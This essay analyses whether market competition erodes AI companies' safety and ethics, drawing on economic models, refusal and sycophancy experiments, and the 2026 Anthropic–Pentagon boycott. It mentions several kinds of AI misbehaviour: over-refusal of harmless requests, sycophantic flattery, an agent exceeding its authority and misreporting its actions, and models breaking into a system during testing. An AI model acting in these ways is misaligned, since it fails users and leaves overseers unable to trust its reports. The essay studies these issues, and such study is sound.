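The most important exception for ethically ambitious companies arises when owners differ in how much they care about ethics. A firm whose owner cares much more than its rivals' owners may be unable to cut its price enough to compete without losing money.

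In the first example, a rival whose owner cares only about profit would choose an ethical level of 0, which brings no costs or restrictions. The careful firm, at 2.25, has costs of 2.25, and its restrictions make its product worth 2.25 less to customers. Its net price (what it charges plus that loss in value) therefore can't go below 4.5 without a loss. If the rival charges 10, the careful firm can match that net price and keep a margin of 5.5. If competition pushes the rival's price down to 2, the careful firm has to lower its ethical level to 1 to match it and break even. If the rival charges 0.2, the careful firm can manage only 0.1. It could keep its standards and charge more, but few customers would stay if they could switch easily.

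Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers dislike ethical conduct and competition becomes extremely intense, every firm's conduct, even that of not-for-profit organisations, approaches that of the least ethical profit-seeking firm. In a market made up only of not-for-profits, all would choose the socially best level of ethical conduct, but the entry of one profit-seeking firm would bring them all down close to its own level. Owners' scruples lose their influence under such competition, but customers, staff and investors who care about ethics still affect what firms do.

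Ponthière and Stevens find that the limit can apply even when customers like ethical conduct. In their numerical example, a firm whose owner cares only about profit chooses an ethical level of 1 because that is what customers will pay for, while a virtuous competitor chooses 1.75. As customers become less attached to either firm, the virtuous firm's level falls to 1.57, then 1.34, then 1.11.

The break-even limit is the best theoretical support for the claim that competition restrains ethically ambitious firms. According to the argument from adoption, customers leave a firm whose restrictions annoy them, but the irrelevance result shows that the firm can often keep them by charging less. The break-even limit explains why a firm whose restrictions go far beyond its rivals' eventually can't. The limit requires a real difference in how much owners care about ethics. If every AI company cared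 equally, even very intense competition could leave their conduct unchanged. The limit doesn't require a race to be first or customers who dislike safety.

The limit doesn't show that the careful firm was spending too much, since the not-for-profits were at the socially best level before the newcomer arrived. According to Ponthière and Stevens, the economist William Baumol was less troubled by such outcomes. He argued in 1991 that the competition that stops firms from being lazy also stops them from doing much good voluntarily, and that this is welcome because company managers shouldn't choose society's goals. On this view, a responsible firm helps governments write good rules and doesn't lobby against them.

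The careful firm may also do better than the limit suggests. Dewatripont and Tirole find that if there are enough careless firms and prices are free to move, a careful firm can sell more than any one of them, because its owner accepts a lower margin to take customers from careless rivals. This works only while the firm can still break even.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Dewatripont and Tirole don't discuss AI companies, so applying their work to these companies is an inference. Prices seem flexible for businesses that pay by how much AI they use, and the price of processing text has fallen steeply. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage in this way. A company can offer these customers a discount to compensate for its restrictions, so the irrelevance result is most likely to hold for them.

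People who use a chatbot for free are closer to the fixed-price case, because a company can't easily charge them less than nothing. Companies compete for them partly through what the chatbot will do, so if these users dislike refusals, more competition should mean fewer refusals. Free users are worth competing for because they may bring in paying customers later. Anthropic's share prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for business sales, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The price isn't completely fixed, though, because companies can offer a larger usage allowance, which works much like a discount for both free users and subscribers on a flat monthly fee.

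Large fixed costs are a bigger problem for the theory, because Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the cost of behaving better grows in proportion to sales. That assumption fits monitoring that runs whenever a customer uses a model, but not testing before release, which costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million.

Suppose each unit of a in the first example costs a firm a fixed 1,000 instead of 1 per sale. A firm with 1,000 customers still chooses a = 2.25. If a second firm takes half of them, each firm spreads the same cost over 500 customers and chooses 1. A firm with 2,000 customers would choose 4. Splitting a market among more firms can therefore reduce safety testing, but making it easier for customers to switch doesn't if the firms stay the same size.

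Not all harm from AI grows with sales. Harm from fraud and bad advice probably does, roughly, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a thief needs to steal a model only once. Some safeguards against such events, such as isolating the computers used for training, also cost about the same however many customers a company has, and customers never notice them. The owner then weighs a fixed cost against a fixed harm, so the strength of competition again doesn't affect the decision, provided the company can afford the safeguard.

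If a safeguard slows every answer, a company with more customers gives up more money for the same reduction in a fixed harm, so it has more reason to skip the safeguard. Dewatripont and Tirole find the same pattern for owners who care about doing the right thing regardless of scale. Competition makes those owners behave worse if it makes each company bigger, and better if it divides the same customers among more companies.

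The theory probably fits worst where speed matters most. It depends on competition reducing what a firm gains from each customer it wins by behaving badly, which offsets the stronger pressure to do so. In many race models, the prize for arriving first is the same however many firms are racing, so this offset is missing. Competition should therefore matter less if AI companies mainly compete for ordinary sales than if they compete for a lasting lead.

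Investors could keep a careful firm above the break-even limit. Dewatripont and Tirole leave out investors willing to pay for a firm's good conduct, but acknowledge that some charities and foundations have such investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. It could lose money on safety for a while. But The New Republic, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. A firm with such commitments needs a healthy margin on its sales, so it would reach the break-even limit well before its price fell to the cost of serving one more customer.

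It is unclear whether Anthropic's investors would knowingly pay for safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times, but the model depends on how much profit the owners will give up. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Because the founders control the company, public shareholders can't vote to cut the safety budget. They can sell their shares, though, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money just when a price war had used up its margin.

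## Whether users leave AI products that refuse or restrict them

How long a careful company can keep cutting its prices depends on how its users react to its restrictions. An AI system's refusal of a harmless request is called an over-refusal. Any refusal can annoy users, but the company loses money only if they leave, and people who say they will stop using a product often carry on. Researchers have measured annoyance and stated intentions to leave, but there is much less public evidence of users actually leaving.

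Which refusals drive people away also matters. Users who leave because a chatbot won't explain how vaccines work push the company to correct a mistake that protected nobody, while users who leave because it won't write scam messages push the company to drop a protection for other people.

### Four ways of opting out

Users can opt out of a restricted AI product by changing its settings, changing provider, running an open-weight model or not using AI.

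Changing the settings costs least, but it works only within the limits that the provider allows, as with Google's adjustable filters.

Changing provider is harder, because the new model may be worse and people have to learn how to use it. But a business doesn't have to leave completely. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found that 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 per cent used open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, so at least 30 per cent used both. If one model refuses a request, such a firm can send it to another and remain a customer of both providers. The first provider loses the income from that task and may not learn why.

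Running an open-weight model gives users the most control, because a provider can't change the copy on their own computers, but they get a less capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. That was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index, which combines many tests.

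These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, possibly because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

Open-weight models also seem to lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Its estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months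 earlier.

Hardware adds to the cost of running an open model. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60 per cent of the price. But that comparison is between models running on a hosting company's servers. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, lists at least 64 chips. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent it from a host, which can set its own rules.

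Not using AI avoids every restriction, but the user gives up whatever the AI would have saved or earned.

How much users lose by leaving therefore depends on the request. Someone whose chatbot won't tell a joke loses almost nothing by switching to a model that is four months behind, but someone who wants help with the most advanced hacking has to use a model that is perhaps six months behind, on a task where those months matter. So competition puts more pressure on companies to fix over-refusals than to release their most dangerous capabilities, at least until open models catch up.

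### How people rate a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how 480 people in the United States reacted to different kinds of refusal. They wrote ordinary-sounding questions, each with a harmless motive and a harmful one. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either to fill a coffee-table book or to find material for insulting particular groups.

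Each participant asked each of four chatbots two questions, one with a harmless motive and one with a harmful motive. In one group, the chatbots fully answered the harmless questions and refused the harmful ones, while in the other group they did the reverse. This produced 3,840 ratings.

The chatbot refused in four ways. It refused directly, gave a reason for refusing, offered help with a safer topic, or partially complied. In what the paper calls partial compliance, the chatbot seemed to cooperate but gave only general information, without saying that it was holding anything back.

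The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The values in the two middle columns are sums of coefficients from one of the paper's regressions.

| Chatbot's answer | Willing to keep using it | Same, harmless motive | Same, harmful motive | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
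| Refusal with a safer topic | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

A direct refusal lowered people's willingness to continue by 3 points, but giving a reason recovered 0.8 points and partial compliance recovered 1.8. A company could therefore keep a restriction and lose less goodwill by explaining it or partly complying.

Over-refusals did more damage than justified refusals. Direct refusals lowered scores by 3.5 points when the motive was harmless and by 2.5 when it was harmful. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that refusals put off people with harmful motives more. But their regression treats the motive, the kind of answer and whether the chatbot responded correctly as separate influences, although in their design the first two determine the third. The regression therefore can't separate their effects, and only totals like those in the table are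 meaningful.

Participants liked full answers best even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. A company that refuses politely still displeases users who want help with something harmful, but less than one that refuses bluntly.

Partial compliance keeps users partly by hiding the refusal. Participants rated it about as transparent as a refusal with a reason (4.4 against 4.3), although the chatbot had deliberately left things out. People who discover the omission may react differently. In Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini's *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, the founders of the security startup Hacktron say they mind hidden restrictions more than an open block on all security work. With an open block, customers at least know the model won't do the job, but with a hidden one they can't tell why it has stopped working for some purpose. A company that hid its refusals to keep casual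 users could lose professional ones.

When Zheng and colleagues did their study, companies did not seem to be designing refusals to keep users. The nine models in the study rarely used partial compliance. The six reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last among the kinds of refusal.

The study measures annoyance and stated intentions under artificial conditions. Participants were acting out motives, and each exchange was a single question with a prepared answer. Some questions, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet, were so innocent that any refusal would have looked absurd. Participants had no work stored in the chatbot or subscription to cancel, and they could not actually leave the product. The ranking of the refusals is therefore more believable than the size of the losses.

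### Whether people choose flattery

A company may also lose users by making its AI less agreeable. Chatbots often flatter people and support whatever they already think, which researchers call sycophancy. A firm that wanted its AI to give honest advice would limit sycophancy, and according to the adoption argument, some users would then leave for a more flattering rival.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the demand for flattery on 1,510 people in the United States. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. Before most of the decisions they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Half of the chats used an ordinary chatbot, and the other half used one also instructed to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning.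 The instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's first inclination from 62 to 77 per cent.

After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The experimenters carried out one of these choices for 1 per cent of participants, so each answer had a small chance of taking effect. That makes the answers better evidence than a stated intention, though much weaker evidence than a cancelled subscription.

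On average, 65 per cent chose the same chatbot again. Participants chose the more flattering version again 1.5 percentage points less often, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and found it slightly less useful and enjoyable. The underlying model had a larger effect. Chats with GPT-5.2 led people to choose the same chatbot over 5 percentage points more often than chats with the older GPT-4o. If this holds outside the experiment, a company gains more by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

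But the ordinary chatbot was already flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. They found no clear increase in flattery since 2024. Companies may already have settled near the level that users like. The experiment didn't include a chatbot less flattering than usual, so it can't show whether a company would lose users by making its chatbot bluntly honest.

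Flattery did less harm to people's decisions than most researchers expected. Of 249 experts who predicted the results, 82 per cent thought that a flattering chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. But the ordinary chatbot moved people about a tenth of a standard deviation away from their initial leaning, apparently because it also mentioned considerations they had missed. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people without a chatbot did, which is a rough measure of what someone loses by not using AI. The more flattering chatbot had no clear effect in either direction.

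Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may be more harmful on subjects tied to people's identity or pride. Their participants also talked to each chatbot for only a few minutes, whereas someone who confides in a companion app every night for a year might come to depend on its approval.

### Evidence that people have left

There seem to be no public figures on how many users a provider lost or gained after tightening or loosening its rules. AI companies could measure this by changing what the chatbot refuses for a random group of users and tracking how many stay, but none appears to have published such a test. Some users moved from ChatGPT to Claude in March 2026, which suggests that switching chatbots is easy but is only weak evidence of how users respond to refusals.

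The growth of open-weight models may reflect their much lower prices rather than demand for unrestricted AI. Tom's Hardware reports that open models filled eight of the top ten places by volume of text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. But Business Standard notes that open models lead in the amount of text they process, not in the number of requests, so a smaller number of large jobs probably accounts for much of their use. People running such jobs may be choosing the cheapest model rather than avoiding refusals.

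Paying customers have mostly stayed with closed models. Closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said the decision to pay for closed models is "workload-specific rather than organization-specific," which suggests that firms leave closed models one task at a time.

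Pedhapati and colleagues give the clearest statement that restrictions drive customers to open models. The founders of Hacktron, which sells security testing, began trying open-weight models partly because closed ones had become unreliable for defensive work. They also feared that export controls might cut off their access. They found that open models were still slightly worse than the best closed ones at rediscovering known flaws in an application. This is one company's account of its own reasons, and it describes testing alternatives rather than leaving closed models. It does show that professionals whose legitimate work looks like an attack have the most reason to leave.

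The earlier competition between the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion shows how hard it is to separate the effect of restrictions from everything else customers care about. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, admitting users from a waiting list and barring violent, sexual and political images. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, whose parameters anyone could download. In September, OpenAI began to let users edit pictures of real faces, which it had forbidden, and then dropped the waiting list. The timing suggests competitive pressure, but OpenAI said it had improved its safeguards.

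Stable Diffusion had looser content rules than DALL-E 2, but it was also free, immediately available and easy to adapt, so its popularity doesn't show how many people wanted to escape DALL-E 2's rules. Switching to an open model was also cheaper in 2022, because Stable Diffusion could run on a good home computer and the strongest open language models of 2026 can't.

### When a restriction is a handicap

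The evidence so far concerns restrictions as something users put up with. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) explains why that would matter in the long run. In one example, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught. The agents with weaker limits generally do better because "they have more options."

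Hendrycks then applies the logic of evolution, which requires that AI agents differ from one another, that new agents resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Companies meet these conditions when they adapt AI agents to their own needs and copy the designs that succeed. Agents with weak limits would then spread even if most developers preferred strong limits. Hendrycks accepts that there are economic incentives to make AI safer but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them.

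The paper's main historical evidence is that systems that learn for themselves, and are harder to understand, replaced programs with explicit rules that people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. This shows that buyers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they prefer an AI with weaker moral limits when two systems perform equally well.

Extra options also help a user only if the AI uses them on the user's behalf. An agent that exceeds its authority and misreports what it did, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests, has more options than an obedient one, but its owner may be worse off. Hendrycks recognises part of this problem and expects that AI that only appears useful, for example by telling people what they want to hear, will spread too. Conlon and Schwardmann found flattery in every model, which fits that prediction, but their participants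 were not interested in even more of it, which suggests that the pressure to flatter has a limit.

### When a restriction wins trust

Ao and Wu reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, people send AI agents to deal with strangers, and a restriction makes the product attractive because it shows the stranger that the agent can't cheat.

Let T be the points for cheating a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual cheating and S for cooperating with a cheat, and let b be the extra satisfaction that cooperative people get from mutual cooperation. Without AI, they cooperate only if they think the chance that a stranger will do so is at least

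κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S)

With the same numbers as before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3), the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0 = 2, so κ is one half. Comparing the two choices directly gives the same answer. If the chance that the stranger cooperates is q, cooperating is worth 6q and cheating is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1, and these are equal when q is one half.

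Selfish people always cheat if they can, so if only 40 per cent of people are cooperative, nobody cooperates and everybody earns 1. A visibly restricted AI makes cooperation possible here too.

Not every cooperative person needs to buy the restricted AI. Those who keep an unrestricted one can still cooperate with anyone who visibly uses the restricted one, so they get part of the benefit without exposing themselves to cheats. If 40 per cent of people are cooperative, the paper's formula implies that 70 per cent of them choose the restricted AI. Selfish people never do, so its market share is 28 per cent.

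The table shows the market as the cooperative share of the population falls. The points exclude the satisfaction of cooperating because Ao and Wu assume that only material earnings determine which type becomes more common.

| Cooperative people in the population | Share of them who choose the restricted AI | Restricted AI's market share | Average points, cooperative people | Average points, selfish people |
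|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 17% (one in six) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first both groups earn more than they would without AI, but selfish people gain more, so they become more common and demand for the restricted product shrinks. The product still sells when the share of people who aren't selfish is well below one half, the point at which cooperation stops being possible without AI.

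The product also depends on whether strangers can see the restriction. If they notice it only half the time, demand disappears when a third of people are cooperative instead of a sixth. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard under which an AI agent publishes a card listing its provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify what the agent is unable to do, so a company that wanted to sell trustworthiness would need someone to vouch for the agent's limits.

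A small flaw in the restriction helps sales. If the restriction fails one time in ten, and strangers know this, demand lasts until the cooperative share falls to about 15.5 per cent. Strangers still trust the AI enough to cooperate, and the failures occasionally let its user avoid being cheated or cheat others. A company could therefore profit from leaving its safeguards slightly unreliable. With these numbers, the result holds only if the failure rate stays below a third.

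### Refusing to deal with unrestricted AI

Demand for a restricted AI can survive if people can see which AI a stranger uses and refuse to deal with them. Suppose that both sides earn 2 points when either refuses. If everyone else uses the restricted AI and turns away anyone who doesn't, a selfish person earns 2 points with an unrestricted AI and 3 with the restricted one. Selfish people then choose the restricted AI too, and it takes the whole market. Selfish and cooperative people then earn the same, and the cooperative ones stop dying out.

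The right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome, because people who expect others to accept unrestricted agents may have little reason to hold out alone. When refusing earns the same 2 points, an outcome that favours selfish people is also possible whenever more than a third of the population is cooperative. If refusing earns only 0.5, less than mutual cheating does, such outcomes are possible even when only about 8 per cent of people are cooperative. That is half the share at which demand for the restricted AI would otherwise have disappeared.

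An online marketplace could change those expectations by admitting only agents with verified limits. A company with a restricted AI would then benefit when the marketplace turned away its rivals' customers, instead of just hoping that its own customers would tolerate its rules. This is only a plausible extension of Ao and Wu's model, which doesn't include marketplaces, prices or competing providers.

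The model also covers only restrictions that reassure someone other than the user. A seller may prefer to deal with an agent that can't lie about a payment, but a chatbot's refusal to explain how vaccines work gives no one a reason to treat its user better. Such over-refusals are simply the handicap that Hendrycks describes, and a rival can win customers by removing them.

Hendrycks also disagrees with Ao and Wu about when trust can help. Hendrycks argues that cooperation based on returning favours protects people only while they have something to offer AI systems, and that it would fade once those systems became far more capable. In Ao and Wu's model, people always choose the AI and instruct it, so the model does not cover what happens after they lose that control.

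As long as people keep control, the two accounts call for different remedies. If limits are always a handicap, a careful company needs rules or institutions that also bind its rivals. If limits fail because cheats exploit the people who accept them, it may be enough to make the limits visible and let users turn cheats away. The second remedy is easier, but it would not help sustain restrictions that protect third parties who never deal with the user, such as a hospital spared a cyberattack.

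## Whether customers choose and pay for ethical conduct and safety

A company could still recover the cost of a restriction that protects strangers if customers preferred companies that do this. Some Americans seemed to act on such a preference at the end of February 2026, when they deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude after a dispute over military AI.

### The weekend after the Pentagon dispute

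Claude was the only leading AI model approved for the US military's classified systems when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to allow its use for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, or lose its contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and the administration blacklisted the company. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the classified network. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

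Users posted "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some shared guides to moving to Claude. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower, where Lee works. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February. Claude took first place in Apple's US App Store the same day, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

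A day-over-day rise of 295 per cent means almost four times as many uninstalls on Saturday as on Friday, but it doesn't show how many people uninstalled the app. Lee contrasts it with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous 30 days, but that average is misleading too. If uninstalls had grown by 9 per cent every day, there would have been thirteen times as many after a month. A count that doubles one day and halves the next has an average daily change of plus 25 per cent, although it hasn't grown.

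Lee's more useful figure is that average daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March were three times the level of the previous 30 days. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day (an invented number), four days at triple the rate would remove an extra 0.8 per cent of users. Some of them may have kept their accounts and used ChatGPT in a browser. Any totals from boycott organisers are unverified, since only OpenAI can count cancellations and anyone can sign a pledge.

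The number of Americans using ChatGPT's app fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday. Much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull, since the number was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier, according to Lee. Claude's daily users in the US rose by about 27 per cent in three days, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude could have doubled its audience by attracting fewer than 2 per cent of ChatGPT's users.

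Claude was also rising before the dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing memories, which made switching easier.

The reaction reached OpenAI's management. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in the App Store rose by 775 per cent on Saturday, and on Monday Altman wrote that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

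### What remained by the autumn

Claude kept growing through the spring, but so did its rivals. The table shows Sensor Tower's estimates of monthly users in 25 markets, as reported in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*.

| Assistant | December 2025 | May 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.05 billion | 1.11 billion | 60 million |
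| Gemini | 533 million | 662 million | 129 million |
| Claude | 60 million | 245 million | 185 million |

Over the same months, ChatGPT's market share fell from 52.8 to 46.4 per cent and Claude's rose from 3 to 10.3 per cent. These shares appear to be each assistant's users divided by the sum of all assistants' users, so ChatGPT's share falls when its users start using Claude as well. Many people seem to have used both. US ChatGPT users who installed Claude in the first quarter of 2026 spent only 5 per cent less time on ChatGPT a month later, according to The Daily Star's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users, data shows*.

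ChatGPT's share was already falling by about one percentage point a month during 2025, and it fell by about 1.3 points a month in early 2026. Nearly a third of Claude's new users were in India, where the dispute with the Pentagon presumably mattered less. In Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*, Seema Shah, Sensor Tower's head of research insights, attributes Claude's growth more to demand from professionals, researchers and developers than to any single event. The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market*, which uses data from before the dispute, reports that Claude's paying US subscribers had already more than tripled in a year. Gemini's had grown even faster, although Google had taken no comparable stand.

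Claude's daily desktop sessions fell in July and August and more US subscribers cancelled, while ChatGPT recovered after OpenAI released new models, according to Asianet Newsable's *a16z report*, which covers a ranking by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. ChatGPT had three times as many paying US consumers as Claude. In September it accounted for more than 81 per cent of sessions across six chatbots, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Any goodwill Anthropic had won in March didn't stop customers from responding to a better product elsewhere.

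Anthropic's revenue followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. Fortune (2026), citing documents seen by Bloomberg, reported revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second. Growth then slowed sharply, with revenue reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to thezvi. The boycott probably explains little of this revenue, because most of it comes from businesses. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* reports that Claude's phone app earns more per user than ChatGPT's, but that neither company makes its billions from phone apps.

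Even if all $200 million of the lost Pentagon contract had been paid within half a year, it would have been just over 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The supply-chain label was the greater threat because it could drive away other companies that sell to the military. People who started using Claude in March may also have indirectly offset part of the loss by bringing it to work, but nobody seems to have published how many did.

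### What users say they would pay

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults who used AI assistants to try to separate the value of privacy from everything else that changes at the same time. Zou, who works at the AI company Profound, recruited participants through the online panel Prolific in June 2026, about three months after the boycott.

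ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent of respondents, Gemini for 25 per cent and Claude for 7 per cent. Yet among those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT on trust, 59 per cent placed Claude higher, as did 66 per cent of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini.

Claude's reputation was weaker among people who didn't use it, and the publicity in March hadn't made it the assistant they trusted most. Of the non-users who had heard of Claude, 41 per cent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, while 54 per cent of ChatGPT's non-users and 60 per cent of Gemini's ranked those assistants that highly. Among Claude's own users, the figure for Claude was 76 per cent. Zou concludes that smaller companies earn trust through use, but acknowledges that people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it.

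In the choice experiment, each participant picked one plan or neither from each of six pairs of invented subscription plans. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether staff might read conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because the features varied independently, Zou could estimate how much each one changed the chance that someone picked a plan.

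A feature's dollar value is its effect on people's choices divided by the effect of a one-dollar price increase. A promise that no human would review conversations raised the chance of a plan being chosen by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by slightly more than one point, so the promise was worth $11.20 a month. People would be evenly split between two otherwise identical plans if the one with the promise cost $11.20 a month more.

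| Feature | Willingness to pay per month | Choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | – | 38% |

Participants valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they considered harmless and $15.24 for the most sensitive ones.

The ranking of these features is more believable than the dollar amounts. Participants spent no money, and Zou left out the cases in which they chose neither plan, so the amounts apply only to people willing to take one of the plans. The plans differed in price and three other features, but not in how well the AI worked. Price was the main reason for 38 per cent of choices, and adding speed or accuracy would presumably have reduced the weight of privacy.

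Actual spending is much lower. More than 80 per cent of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The sample may also contain people who are unusually willing to pay. A quarter of its ChatGPT users said they paid for a personal subscription. Asianet Newsable reports that 4.5 per cent of US consumers had a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August, which is roughly one in ten AI users, since nearly half of US consumers use AI.

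### Which ethical principles users want

Privacy protects the customer, so people may pay for it purely out of self-interest. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested a wider range of ethical principles on 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. They hoped to give companies a commercial reason for ethical design because they think moral arguments have failed to persuade them.

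Carroll and colleagues asked participants to imagine dealing with a medical, financial or educational AI system and to choose 11 times between two systems. Each system was described by four of 11 principles that recur in ethics guidelines around the world, such as "designed to be fair in operation". The descriptions did not include a price.

Privacy came first, followed by fairness and transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last. The differences were modest, though. By the paper's estimates, if two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, about 56 per cent of people would choose privacy. For non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm, the figure would be 54 per cent.

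These averages hide small groups with strong views. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their choices. The table shows the chance, calculated from each group's estimates, that a member would prefer a system with a given principle to one that offered solidarity instead.

| Group | Share of participants | Prefers privacy | Prefers non-maleficence | Prefers responsibility |
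|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 56% | 54% | 53% |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 83% | 53% | 57% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 66% | 89% | 67% |

The largest group chose almost at random, with a slight preference for systems whose makers took responsibility. Carroll and colleagues think people in this group may trust institutions to oversee AI, and suggest that regulation or certification would serve them better. Some may have just clicked through a repetitive task. A company could build a business serving the 8 per cent who care strongly about harm, but the experiment can't show what they would pay.

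Preferences also depended on the country and the use. Non-maleficence mattered more than average in Australia and very little in China. It mattered more for medical AI, where participants imagined being the patient. Like the passengers in Ralston's comparison with air travel, they wanted safety for themselves.

Users' preferences may not be enough to make AI ethical. Carroll and colleagues advise that developers of health systems for Western users can reasonably give less priority to sustainability and solidarity, because those users do. These are the principles most concerned with people other than the buyer and seller. A company that followed this advice would move towards what is best for buyers, which can be well short of what is best for society.

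### What business customers require

Businesses can put their requirements into contracts, and large ones can make a supplier negotiate. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei as saying that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand. A 2026 dispute over stored data is better evidence of what they insist on.

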